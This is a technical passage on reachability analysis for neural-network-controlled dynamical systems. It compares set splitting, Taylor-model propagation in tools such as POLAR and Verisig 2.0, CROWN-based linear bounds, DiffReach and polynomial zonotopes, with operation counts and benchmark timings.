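The unicycle example gives a rough check on error growth in practice. Its heading follows θ' = u₂, so a = 0 and the unlinked factor for a steering gain K is 1 + 0.2K. Schilling and colleagues divided the initial heading range, which is 0.01 wide, into eight parts, and after 50 periods every computed heading lay in a target range 0.12 wide. The width of each part therefore grew at most 96-fold, or by less than 10 percent per period on average. With a constant gain of 1 and no link, it would have grown about 9,100-fold. Either the network's steering reacts only weakly to the heading, with an average gain below roughly 0.5, or the software preserves more of the link than the printed algorithm does. The paper doesn't report the widths of the computed inputs, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

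### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set is sound because each run of the algorithm encloses all trajectories from its own box, so the union of the results encloses all trajectories from X₀.

In the first example, the real pairs of state and input lie on a line from (−1, 2) to (1, −2). An unlinked merge covers this line with a rectangle of area 8. If we split the initial states into ten equal intervals, each has its own narrow input range, and ten small rectangles with a total area of 0.8 cover the line. Within each rectangle the verifier still pairs states with wrong inputs, but those inputs belong to nearby states.

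Each interval still widens by a factor of 1.316 per period, as the whole set did. The half-width of the union of all computed sets is:

| Number of intervals | After ten periods | After twenty periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 241 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 24.2 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exact | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Using ten times as many intervals removes about nine tenths of the excess, but keeping the excess constant requires about 32 percent more intervals for each additional control period. Splitting therefore works well over a short horizon or when the growth factor is close to 1. It also reduces the errors from curved terms and activation functions, which shrink with the set, as the earlier sections showed.

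The computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each of n variables into ten parts gives 10ⁿ boxes, which is 10,000 for the unicycle's four states, a million for cruise control's six and 10¹² for the airplane's twelve. In the original unicycle experiment, each box took about four seconds. At that speed, 10,000 boxes would take 11 hours on one processor, a million would take 46 days and 10¹² about 127,000 years.

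Verifiers therefore split only some variables and place cuts where they help most. In JuliaReach's example script *Inverted Pendulum*, the initial angle lies between 1 and 1.175 and the initial speed between 0 and 0.2, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onwards. The script cuts the angle at 1.1 and 1.16 and the speed at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18, which gives 12 boxes, with the smallest where angle and speed are highest. Trajectories from that corner probably come closest to the upper limit, because a run from the slightly higher angle of 1.2, with speed 0.2, exceeds it at 0.5 seconds. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest box would need 120 boxes.

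Those cuts were chosen by hand, but a program can also choose them. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the network verifier ReluVal halves the input with the largest product of gradient and width. For closed loops, the same paper proposes running a few simulations and halving the variable whose split best separates the controller's actions. Trapiello and colleagues keep symbolic variables through the whole loop. They decide where to cut by comparing how strongly each initial variable influences the final set, and they use the variables that represent approximation errors to judge how loose the set is. Algorithm 1 as printed can't trace the influence of the initial variables because it drops the link to them at the network's output.

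The boxes can be analyzed in parallel because none needs results from another. With 24 processors, the unicycle's 24 boxes could ideally finish in the time of the slowest one. Schilling and colleagues call the analysis "embarrassingly parallelizable" but ran the boxes one after another. According to *Domain splitting* in JuliaReach's documentation for plants without a controller, the package computes the flowpipes of several initial sets on multiple threads by default. Extra processors speed up the analysis at most in proportion to their number, so they can't offset exponential growth for plants with many variables.

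The separate runs can also duplicate work. In the unicycle experiment, the sets from different boxes soon largely overlapped because the controller steered the trajectories to roughly the same states. The analysis then repeated similar calculations 24 times for the remaining periods. Merging the sets at that point would save time, but the merged set would be wider than each one and so could grow more in later periods.

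### The parts of ClosedLoopReachability

The package represents a closed loop as a structure called ControlledPlant. The TORA column below comes from the first scenario in JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*.

| Field | Meaning | Value for TORA |
|---|---|---|
| ivp | differential equation and initial set | four states plus one input with derivative zero |
| controller | the controller, usually a neural network | three hidden layers of 100 neurons |
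| vars | which variables are states, inputs or disturbances | states 1 to 4, input 5 |
| period | control period τ | 1 |
| preprocessing | the function p2c | not set |
| postprocessing | the function c2p | subtract 10 |

The initial set gives the input a placeholder value of zero, which the algorithm replaces when it queries the controller at time zero. In the unicycle script, JuliaReach lists the disturbance as a third kind of variable, so the model has seven variables, but the network receives only the four states.

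Users can also put p2c and c2p into the network. The controller in JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* has two layers with identity activations, which represent the linear maps before and after the network proper. DeepZ handles such layers exactly, so including the maps in the network loses no precision.

The function solve runs the analysis. Its options correspond closely to the steps of Algorithm 1:

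| Option | Role | Default |
|---|---|---|
| T or tspan | time horizon or time span | required |
| algorithm_plant | plant analysis in line 7, such as TMJets | required |
| algorithm_controller | network analysis in line 4, such as DeepZ | required |
| reconstruction_method | interface between plant and controller | TaylorModelReconstructor() |
| splitter | how to split the initial set | NoSplitter() |
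| input_splitter | a second splitter | NoSplitter() |

The documentation doesn't explain how the two splitters differ. The name input_splitter suggests that it divides the network's input set, which would reduce the errors of the network analysis without restarting the plant analysis from smaller boxes. In the example scripts, BoxSplitter takes either the number of parts for each variable or, as in the pendulum script, a list of cut points.

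The result is a collection of flowpipes, each with the control inputs that the analysis computed for it. The user writes a function that checks these flowpipes against the requirement. The TORA script encloses each reach set in a box and tests whether the box lies within [−2, 2] for all four states. The unicycle script encloses only the last reach set, at its end time, because the requirement is to arrive in the target.

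A separate function, `simulate`, runs random trajectories (ten by default) and can include the corners of the initial set. Simulations can reveal that the enclosure is looser than necessary or that the model contains an error.

A printed success message also needs checking against the script's settings. On the TORA page, the first scenario ends with the message "The property is satisfied" after about 0.1 seconds, but the page sets its verification option to false, which turns off splitting and limits the run to two control periods. The full proof covers twenty periods with splitting.

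## The cost of carrying Taylor models through the whole network

Algorithm 1 loses the link between the control input and the state at the network's output. A verifier can keep this link by sending the state's Taylor model through the network. Every neuron's value, and therefore the control input, is then a polynomial in the initial-state variables plus a remainder. The plant analysis can use this input without converting between Taylor models and zonotopes.

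*Verisig* (2018) uses the fact that the sigmoid function solves a quadratic differential equation, so a tool for differential equations can analyse the network together with the plant. The tool has to integrate a variable for each neuron. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, later replaced this integration with a Taylor series for each activation function. They report that this improved scalability by an order of magnitude without losing precision.

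Three later tools refine this method. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) handles sigmoid and tanh networks. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any continuous activation function, including ReLU. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a tighter treatment of ReLU and runs the network analysis on several processor threads.

### One layer in polynomial form

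The affine part of a layer computes an exact weighted sum of the previous layer's polynomials. It also adds up their remainders, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

For the activation function, the verifier bounds the range of the neuron's input z and approximates the function on that range with a polynomial and an error bound. It then substitutes z's Taylor model into this polynomial, which requires multiplying Taylor models. The polynomial part of the product of p₁ ± r₁ and p₂ ± r₂ is p₁p₂ without the terms above the chosen degree. The remainder must cover the dropped terms, p₁ times ±r₂, p₂ times ±r₁ and the small product of the two remainders.

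POLAR approximates an activation function with either a Taylor polynomial around the centre of the range, which requires the function to be differentiable, or a Bernstein polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial of degree k uses only the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points, so the function only has to be continuous. For ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial never falls below the function, and the gap between them is largest at z = 0. POLAR therefore lowers the polynomial by half of that gap and adds a remainder of plus or minus the same amount. At degree 1, this gives the same band as DeepZ.

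The two-neuron network from the zonotope section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows what a higher degree adds. Both neurons have the input range [−2, 2]. At degree 2, the enclosure of ReLU is

z²/8 + z/2 + 0.25 ± 0.25.

Substituting the two inputs and subtracting gives the output x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ ± 0.5. DeepZ's expression amounts to x₂ ± 1. Both have the range [−2, 2], but the error term unrelated to the state is half as large in the polynomial. The term 0.5x₁x₂ also captures some of the network's curvature. The network returns 2x₂ at x₁ = 1 and zero at x₁ = −1, while the polynomial without its error term gives 1.5x₂ and 0.5x₂.

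In later control periods, the state is still a polynomial in the same initial-state variables, so terms can cancel across the whole run. Huang and colleagues prove that substituting a particular initial state into the Taylor model gives a box that contains the trajectory from that state at the chosen time. The sets from Algorithm 1 don't allow this substitution.

### Counting the operations

Suppose each neuron's polynomial has N terms. An affine layer with w inputs and m neurons then takes m × w × N multiplications, compared with m × w × q for a zonotope with q generators. An activation polynomial of degree k takes k − 1 products of Taylor models per neuron. If the verifier works out every term of a product, including those it will drop, one product takes N² multiplications. At degree 3, the numbers are:

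| | 4 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms per neuron | 35 | 84 | 455 |
| Multiplications per product, all terms | 1,225 | 7,056 | 207,025 |
| Multiplications per product, kept terms only | 165 | 455 | 2,925 |

With 12 variables, about 99 percent of the multiplications in a product are used only to bound terms that the verifier drops. It could instead group the terms by degree and multiply the ranges of the groups, which takes little computation but gives a looser bound. The last two rows of the table are therefore the extremes of this tradeoff between speed and precision.

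The next table compares one pass through a whole network, assuming that every neuron needs an approximation and that the zonotope starts with one generator per variable. The quadrotor, which Huang and colleagues use to test POLAR, has 12 state variables and a sigmoid network with three outputs.

| Network | Zonotope | Degree-3 polynomials, kept terms only | Degree-3 polynomials, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
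| Unicycle: 4 variables, one layer of 500 | 0.51 million | 0.27 million | 1.33 million |
| TORA: 4 variables, three layers of 100 | 3.11 million | 0.82 million | 1.45 million |
| Quadrotor: 12 variables, three layers of 64 | 0.93 million | 5.29 million | 83.7 million |
| Quadrotor with 6 of the 12 variables fixed | 0.88 million | 0.94 million | 3.48 million |

Polynomials need few multiplications when the plant has few variables. On the TORA network, they need fewer than zonotopes do, even when the verifier computes every term. A zonotope gains generators in every layer, while a Taylor model puts the activation error into a single interval per neuron and stays the same size.

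The number of variables affects the amount of computation far more than the width of the network. The activations of the unicycle's 500 neurons take about 1.2 million multiplications with 4 variables, but would take 207 million with 12. The last row of the table helps in interpreting the published quadrotor results, because only the three positions and three speeds start from intervals in that benchmark, while the six angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The polynomials need no terms for fixed variables, so the test takes about 24 times less computation than it would if all 12 state variables started from intervals.

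Splitting also changes the comparison. JuliaReach needed 24 boxes for the unicycle in its original experiment, so its zonotope passes take about 12 million multiplications per control period, against 1.33 million for one polynomial pass. If keeping the link removes the need to split, the polynomials take less computation. For the quadrotor with 12 free variables, one polynomial pass takes as much computation as about 90 zonotope passes, but halving the ranges of just seven variables gives 128 boxes and so 128 zonotope passes.

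### Where the polynomials lose precision

Wide input ranges cause the largest activation errors. For tanh, the largest errors of three approximations, before any safety margin, are:

| Range of z | DeepZ's band | Taylor, degree 3 | Bernstein, degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.00066 | 0.0000013 | 0.0001 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.342 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.823 | 1.63 | 0.21 |

On the narrow range, the Taylor polynomial is about 500 times more accurate than DeepZ's band. On the widest range, the polynomial's error is larger than the largest value of tanh. Raising the degree makes the error worse there, because the Taylor series of tanh around zero diverges beyond about ±1.57.

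The Bernstein polynomial still works there, but POLAR has to bound the polynomial's error by comparing it with the function at sample points and adding a margin for the gaps between them. With 100 samples on [−0.1, 0.1], the margin would be 0.002, about 20 times the actual error. POLAR therefore computes both the Taylor and Bernstein approximations for each neuron and keeps the one with the smaller remainder, which roughly doubles the activation work.

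It has to make this choice after the substitution, because a closer fit to the activation function can lead to a larger remainder. For two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of about ±0.047 for the closer fit and ±0.025 for the other. Direct calculation from their printed coefficients gives about ±0.026 and ±0.025, so the closer fit does have the larger remainder, but the difference is much smaller than they report.

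ReLU is hard to approximate with polynomials because of its corner at zero. On the range [−2, 2], the remainder falls from ±0.5 at degree 1 to ±0.25 at degree 2. Degree 3 gives no improvement, degree 4 gives ±0.19 and degree 8 gives ±0.14. With four variables, a polynomial has 15 terms at degree 2 and 495 at degree 8. Splitting is therefore a better way to reduce ReLU errors than raising the degree.

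Truncation moves part of the state's influence into the remainder. If the verifier limits the polynomials in the two-neuron example to degree 1, it has to replace the term 0.5x₁x₂ with ±0.5. The output becomes x₂ ± 1, the same as DeepZ's result, so computing the quadratic term does not tighten the enclosure.

The remainders also grow from layer to layer, because interval arithmetic can't cancel errors. Suppose two neurons have errors of ±r and every following layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. After two layers, the outputs are twice the original values, so their true errors are ±2r, but interval arithmetic gives ±4r. After ten layers, the true errors are ±32r and interval arithmetic gives ±1,024r.

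The products in the activation step add to this growth. When Huang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 on the quadrotor, three control periods took more than five hours. In the fourth, the remainders of the network's outputs reached 10¹⁵.

### Symbolic remainders and preconditioning

POLAR limits the growth with symbolic remainders, a method that Huang and colleagues adapted from the analysis of differential equations. The verifier stores each layer's new error as a box, together with a matrix that records how later layers transform it. At each later layer, the verifier updates the matrix with that layer's weights and the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. It converts the stored errors to an interval only at the end. In the ten-layer example, it would multiply the matrices first and get the exact ±32r. The nonlinear terms of the activation polynomials still need interval bounds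 in every layer.

A box that passes through a matrix becomes a zonotope, so a verifier with symbolic remainders effectively carries a zonotope of activation errors alongside its polynomials. This adds some of the computation of a zonotope analysis, and the time for a pass grows with the square of the number of layers instead of linearly. On the TORA network, the extra matrix products take about 1.1 million multiplications, compared with 1.45 million for the polynomials. At the output, POLAR encloses the accumulated errors in a box, so the plant analysis doesn't receive the relations between the errors of different control inputs.

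Verisig 2.0 applies preconditioning to the network, as described for the plant in the section on flowpipes. In each layer, it factors the matrix of linear coefficients into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a triangular matrix R. It applies the activation function to a simple model that contains only Q and no remainder, then substitutes the rest of the Taylor model into the result. This reduces the extra range that a badly oriented set would add in the activation step.

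Verisig 2.0 also uses shrink wrapping once a remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent of the Taylor model's total range. It replaces the whole model with its bounding box and gives each side of the box a new symbolic variable. The next control input is a polynomial in these new variables, which preserves the dependency between input and state. But the box loses the relations between the state variables and the connection to the initial state. Ivanov and colleagues say that a more elaborate version gave no better precision in their initial experiments, and warn that frequent shrink wrapping can add error.

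### What the authors measured

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR's components on the quadrotor over 50 control periods of 0.1 seconds. They varied the radius of the initial intervals and the polynomial degree, and switched Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders on and off. The table shows the final width of the altitude's remainder and the total running time. "Failed" means that the tool could not complete all 50 periods.

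| Initial radius | Degree | Taylor polynomials only | With Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.0011, 289 s |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018, 352 s | 0.00022, 287 s |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0016, 431 s | 0.00019, 304 s |
| 0.2 | 2 | failed | failed |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090, 721 s | 0.0016, 394 s |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050, 761 s | 0.00081, 396 s |
| 0.4 | 3 | failed | failed |
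| 0.4 | 4 | failed | 0.037, 1,271 s |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. At radius 0.1 and degree 3, they alone reduce the remainder from 0.0018 to 0.00022, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduce it only to 0.0017. With both enabled, POLAR didn't use the Bernstein polynomial for any of the 9,600 activations in that run. At radius 0.4, POLAR used it for 3.25 percent of activations, and the run succeeded only with both techniques. The network uses sigmoid functions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much Bernstein polynomials help with ReLU.

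The additional techniques also saved time. Huang and colleagues explain that tighter sets reduce the computation needed in the rest of the analysis. The size of the initial set had a stronger effect than any other setting. At degree 4, doubling its radius from 0.2 to 0.4 made the remainder 46 times as wide and more than tripled the running time.

The operation count is a better guide to how the work can grow with the number of variables than to running times like these. With six free variables, going from degree 3 to degree 4 raises the count for a network pass about eightfold, from 3.5 to 27 million multiplications, but the measured total time rose by only 6 percent at radius 0.1 and by less than 1 percent at radius 0.2. The 50 passes at degree 4 need about 1.4 billion multiplications, which a processor can do in seconds, yet the run at radius 0.4 took 1,271 seconds, including the plant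 analysis. Most of the time probably goes into work that the count leaves out, such as bounding ranges, rounding intervals outwards and managing lists of terms. Many of the terms may also be zero.

The published evidence on the effect of network size is mixed. Huang and colleagues verified the quadrotor with networks of two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, all with an initial radius of 0.05, and they report that POLAR scales well with both depth and width. Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on a mountain-car benchmark, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. On one core, the analysis took 52 seconds for two layers of 16 neurons and 4,311 seconds for two layers of 200. The time grew 83-fold, while the number of neurons grew 12.5-fold and the number of weights 134-fold. The remainders also grew much faster with the larger network. Ivanov and colleagues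 caution that this growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets, and they leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

A verifier can analyse the neurons of one layer in parallel, but the measured gains are modest. Verisig 2.0 ran 3.5 times faster on 40 cores than on one for the larger mountain-car network, and only 1.07 times faster for a racing car whose network has two layers of 64 neurons. Ivanov and colleagues report a 21-fold speed-up over the earlier Verisig, but this compares Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores with a tool that runs on one. On one core, Verisig 2.0 was about five times faster than the earlier version on the same benchmark.

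Wang and colleagues separate the time for the network from the time for the plant, on a six-core processor:

| Benchmark | Network, one thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant, one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, two ReLU layers of 20 | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |
| Cruise control, three tanh layers of 20 | 4.4 s | 2.6 s | 0.14 s |
| Spacecraft docking, two tanh layers of 64 | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 29.8 s |
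| Quadrotor, three sigmoid layers of 64 | 809.4 s | 316.8 s | 197.6 s |

On the quadrotor, analyzing the network takes 80 percent of the single-thread time, and 12 threads make that part 2.6 times faster. On the smallest network, the overhead of starting threads makes the analysis six times slower. ReLU networks tend to be faster to analyze than smooth ones of the same size. On a three-state plant whose controller has three layers of 100 neurons, the network analysis took 1.8 seconds for ReLU and 3.7 for sigmoid. Stable ReLU neurons probably explain part of the difference, since they need no polynomial product.

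The exact ReLU bound is one of the main improvements since the first version of POLAR. Huang and colleagues first used it in a 2022 competition entry. Wang and colleagues report that it cut the running time on the ReLU version of this three-state benchmark from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and gave tighter sets. They also name the number of states, the length of the control period and the number of periods as the main obstacles to larger problems. The 2026 competition report has no newer results for POLAR-Express or Verisig 2.0, because it covers only JuliaReach, CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax.

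## Methods that keep a link between state and input

Algorithm 1 drops the relation between input and state, while tools such as POLAR keep it by computing a polynomial for every neuron. Several verifiers keep part of it by approximating the control input with a linear function of the state, or a polynomial with few terms, and adding an interval for the approximation error. The plant analysis can then cancel the part of the input that depends on the state, but not the error.

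### How far an approximate link shrinks the set

In the loop x' = x + u with u = −2x and a control period of 0.1 seconds, the true set shrinks by a factor of 0.895 per period, and the unlinked analysis enlarges it by 1.316. Suppose a network analysis returns u = −2x ± δ. The state after one period is then

x(τ) = 1.105x + 0.105u = 0.895x ± 0.105δ.

If x lies within ±r, the new state lies within ±(0.895r + 0.105δ), so the computed set shrinks as long as r is larger than δ and settles at ±δ. More generally, for the plant x' = ax + u with u = −Kx ± δ and K > a, the set settles at ±δ/(K − a), so a larger K gives a smaller final set for the same error. The control period doesn't affect this limit, provided it is short enough to keep α − βK positive.

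Starting from ±1, the half-width of the computed set develops as follows:

| Periods | No link, δ = 0 | Link, δ = 0.1 | Link, δ = 0.01 | Link, δ = 0.01, errors left in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 241 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 900,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 3,000 |

The last column shows the result when the verifier uses the right linear relation but stores the error in the remainder of a Taylor model. In the next period the state is a polynomial plus ±ρ, and the network analysis returns an input whose remainder is ±(2ρ + δ). The polynomial parts of state and input cancel, but the two remainders don't because the link between them is lost, so ρ grows by the unlinked factor of 1.316 in every period.

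To get the tightest possible bounds, the verifier has to turn old errors back into symbolic variables. With one state variable, it can rewrite the whole interval exactly as r·s, where s ranges over [−1, 1]. With several state variables, it needs shrink wrapping, symbolic remainders or extra variables.

A constant δ is also pessimistic for most networks. It applies, for example, when the verifier computes the bound once for a large region. If the verifier recomputes the bound on each new set, the error usually falls as the set narrows, so the set can keep shrinking.

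### Linear bounds from CROWN

CROWN computes its linear bounds by working backwards through the network. It writes an output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with a line above or below its activation function, depending on the sign of the weight. It repeats this layer by layer until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs.

For an unstable ReLU with range [l, u], the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can choose α separately for each bound. In the earlier example ReLU(ReLU(x)) with x in [−1, 1], setting α = 0 lets the verifier show that the first ReLU never returns a negative number, so the second is stable. The final result is 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, compared with DeepZ's 0.333x + 0.333 ± 0.333.

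The backward passes take about as much computation as a zonotope pass. For the TORA network with three layers of 100 neurons, they need about 2.2 million multiplications by weights if the lower and upper bounds have different slopes, while a DeepZ pass needs 3.1 million.

A Taylor model has one polynomial and one interval, so the two bounds fit into it without loss only if they have the same slope. Take the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]². With flat lower lines, CROWN gives

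−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

The tightest linear Taylor model that covers both bounds is 0.5x₂ ± 1.5. If the lower lines are parallel to the upper ones, the result is x₂ ± 1, which has a smaller error and captures the dependence on x₂ better. However, if a verifier uses parallel lines with DeepZ's slopes at every neuron, its backward pass multiplies the same matrices as DeepZ and gives the same bounds. CROWN's advantage therefore depends on choosing other slopes where they help, such as the flat line in the nested example.

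CROWN-Reach combines the plant analysis of Flow* with auto_LiRPA, a library that bounds the controller's output by functions of the state. Substituting the state's Taylor model into these bounds gives the control input as a Taylor model in the same symbolic variables. But Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that methods like CROWN-Reach and POLAR typically connect the plant and controller analyses only through intervals, for instance by converting the Taylor model to an interval before applying CROWN.

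This description doesn't fit POLAR, which propagates the state's polynomial through the network. Giving CROWN a box as the network's input need not break the link either, because the result is still a linear function of x, which the verifier can evaluate on the full Taylor model. The box only makes the error larger, because CROWN then allows for states outside the set. If every state in the two-neuron example satisfies x₁ = x₂ = s, the second neuron always receives zero. A verifier that uses this fact gets the output s + 0.5 ± 0.5, while one that gives CROWN the surrounding square gets s ± 1.

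### The interface in DiffReach

Shen and Chou's own framework, DiffReach, avoids the box. It runs on GPUs through JAX, a Python library that also computes derivatives automatically. A state in Shen and Chou's framework has the form c + Az plus a remainder, where z contains the symbolic variables and time. The exchange at each sampling instant has five steps, shown with the state x = 0.9s ± 0.02 and a network that computes u = −2x with an approximation error of ±0.01:

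1. DiffReach evaluates the plant's Taylor model at the sampling instant, which gives x = 0.9s ± 0.02.
2. It replaces the remainder with a variable r in [−0.02, 0.02] and treats the formula 0.9s + r as an extra first layer of the network. CROWN requires a box of inputs, and the pair (s, r) ranges over one.
3. CROWN, restricted to a shared slope, returns −1.8s − 2r − 0.01 ≤ u ≤ −1.8s − 2r + 0.01.
4. DiffReach bounds the term −2r by ±0.04 and adds the gap between the two bounds, so u = −1.8s ± 0.05.
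5. It adds u to the state as a variable with derivative zero and integrates the plant over the control period in smaller steps.

The proof in the paper's appendix treats r as the only source of uncertainty in step 4. A sound remainder must also contain the ±0.01, which the main text includes when describing how to convert a pair of bounds into a Taylor model.

State and input now share s, so after 0.1 seconds the state is 0.805s ± 0.027. If step 4 had kept r as a variable, the remainder would be ±0.019. The difference is the loss listed in the last column of the table. DiffReach limits this loss inside the plant analysis by starting each integration step from a linear expression x = c + Sy and keeping a short record of earlier remainders in symbolic form.

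The fixed format gives every set the same number of coefficients, which makes GPU computation practical. Shen and Chou tested a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state and 18 input variables. With time as a further variable, the linear part of the model needs 91 coefficients for each of the 90 variables, and a full quadratic part would need another 4,186.

DiffReach can add one group of quadratic terms, the products of time with the other variables. These products let the width of the set change during a step. In the earlier plant x' = −x² with x(0) = 1 + 0.1s, the term −0.2st accounts for most of the contraction. All other nonlinear terms go into the remainder.

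On the swarm, the computed position ranges after 100 steps of 0.02 seconds were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The analysis took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed set grew from 1.9 times the sampled volume at the standard horizon to 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude the 42 percent of runs in which the set became infinitely large. Splitting the three angles into eight boxes reduced this share to 24 percent and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2. Samples underestimate the true set, so the ratios somewhat overstate how loose the computed sets are. The infinite sets still show that a linear link doesn't prevent divergence.

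Automatic differentiation can also reduce the loss, because it can compute the gradient of the computed set's size with respect to the network's weights. Shen and Chou add this size to the training objective. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate, but their computed sets were much smaller.

### One linear expression for the whole loop

DiffReach removes the conversion to a zonotope but still uses two kinds of analysis. Trapiello and colleagues use a single one, the symbolic zonotope, which is a zonotope whose columns carry the names of their variables. Their network analysis uses essentially the same bands as DeepZ and returns the input as

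u = c + Gs + He,

where s contains the variables of the state and e contains one new variable for each activation error. DeepZ computes the same columns, but Algorithm 1 passes them on without their names.

In one of their examples, the next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with a disturbance w in [−1, 1]. The initial state is 0.5 + 0.5s₁, and the network analysis gives u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂. A linear enclosure of the sine is 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄. Subtracting term by term gives

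0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

which varies by ±0.45. If the state and input had separate variables, the result would vary by ±0.85.

Named variables also help when the model takes several steps while the input stays constant. If x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u, then x(2) = x(0). With x(0) and u in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3] for x(2), but the symbolic calculation gives the exact range [−1, 1].

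The number of variables grows in every period, so Trapiello and colleagues keep at most q of them and enclose the effect of the rest with new, independent ones. They apply this order reduction after the plant update, when the terms common to state and input have already cancelled, whereas Algorithm 1 reduces the network's output before the update. Carrying more variables adds a modest amount of computation. A pass through the TORA network takes 5.1 million multiplications by weights if the state carries 100 variables, compared with 3.1 million if it carries 4.

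The method is restricted mostly by its plant model. It works in discrete time, so for a differential equation the verifier must add a bound on the discretization error. It also replaces each nonlinear function in the plant with a line and an error band. For a product, it keeps the linear terms exact and replaces the quadratic terms with a new error variable. For example, with s between −1 and 1, the square of 1 + 0.1s becomes 1.005 + 0.2s ± 0.005.

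In RINO, Goubault and Putot keep the plant's differential equation, insert the network into its right-hand side, and expand the solution as a power series in time. They compute the coefficients by automatic differentiation, using linear expressions with error variables in place of numbers. They derive the expressions for tanh and sigmoid from the exponential function rather than from special bands.

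Each integration step replaces quadratic terms with new error variables, so shorter steps don't always give tighter ranges. On a two-variable benchmark, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = ux₂² − x₁, with a tanh controller, a step of 0.05 seconds gave a final range for x₁ of width 0.12. A step of 0.01 seconds gave a width of 0.24, and the analysis took 3.4 seconds instead of 0.7. On most of the other benchmarks the step length made little difference.

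RINO also computes inner approximations, which contain only values that the system can reach. It derives them from the mean value theorem. On [0, 1], the sine is 0.479 at the midpoint and has a slope between 0.54 and 1. Its range therefore lies within 0.479 ± 0.5 and must contain 0.479 ± 0.27. If a forbidden region starts at 0.7, the second interval proves that the function enters it. Goubault and Putot use this method to prove a violation on the same two-variable plant with a sigmoid controller, where the outer enclosure could only show that a violation was possible. However, the inner sets are often empty. For TORA with a tanh controller, RINO found inner ranges for only two of the four state variables.

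### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets, which linear expressions can't. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses Kochdumper and Althoff's definition, in which each dependent generator is multiplied by a product of powers of shared variables, such as s₁²s₂, and each independent generator is multiplied by its own variable.

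A Taylor model with variables in [−1, 1] converts to this form exactly. Every term of the polynomials becomes a dependent generator, and the remainder becomes independent generators along the axes. The curved example from the section on conversion has the centre (1.7, 1.2) and these generators:

| Scaled by | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| s₂ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
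| s₁² | 0.6 | 0 |
| s₂² | 0 | 0.6 |

An ordinary zonotope had to enclose the last two rows in a box. As with structured zonotopes, converting back to a Taylor model is also exact if the independent generators are parallel to the axes.

The toolbox CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear plants. It replaces the plants' nonlinear functions with polynomials and adds rigorous error bounds. If the network analysis also uses polynomial zonotopes, the input is already a polynomial in the same variables as the state, so the verifier doesn't have to convert anything.

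To keep curved relations through the network, the activation functions need polynomial enclosures as well. For ReLU on [−2, 2], Trapiello and colleagues give

0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.125 ± 0.125.

The error is a quarter of DeepZ's and half that of the degree-2 Bernstein enclosure. Their formula applies when neither end of the range is more than twice as far from zero as the other, and its error is then at most three eighths of the linear error. For the two-neuron network, the squares combine and the output becomes x₂ + x₁x₂ ± 0.25. The input for any given state is therefore known to within 0.25, compared with 1 for DeepZ.

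The polynomial result doesn't guarantee a tighter interval immediately. It gives the difference x₂ − N(x) as −x₁x₂ ± 0.25, with the range [−1.25, 1.25], while DeepZ's linear expression gives the exact range [−1, 1]. But DeepZ's difference consists only of error variables, while most of the polynomial difference is still a known function of the state, which can cancel with other terms in later periods.

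Repeated squaring makes the computation grow. In another example by Trapiello and colleagues, a neuron receives 0.5 − 0.5s₁ + s₁s₂, and after one quadratic ReLU enclosure its output has seven terms, up to s₁²s₂². The activation errors make this worse. If the verifier treats them as shared variables, a layer of 100 neurons adds 100 variables to every later square. If it treats them as independent generators, it can't compute the squares exactly. In (p + e)² = p² + 2pe + e², it has to enclose the term 2pe, which loses part of the relation to p.

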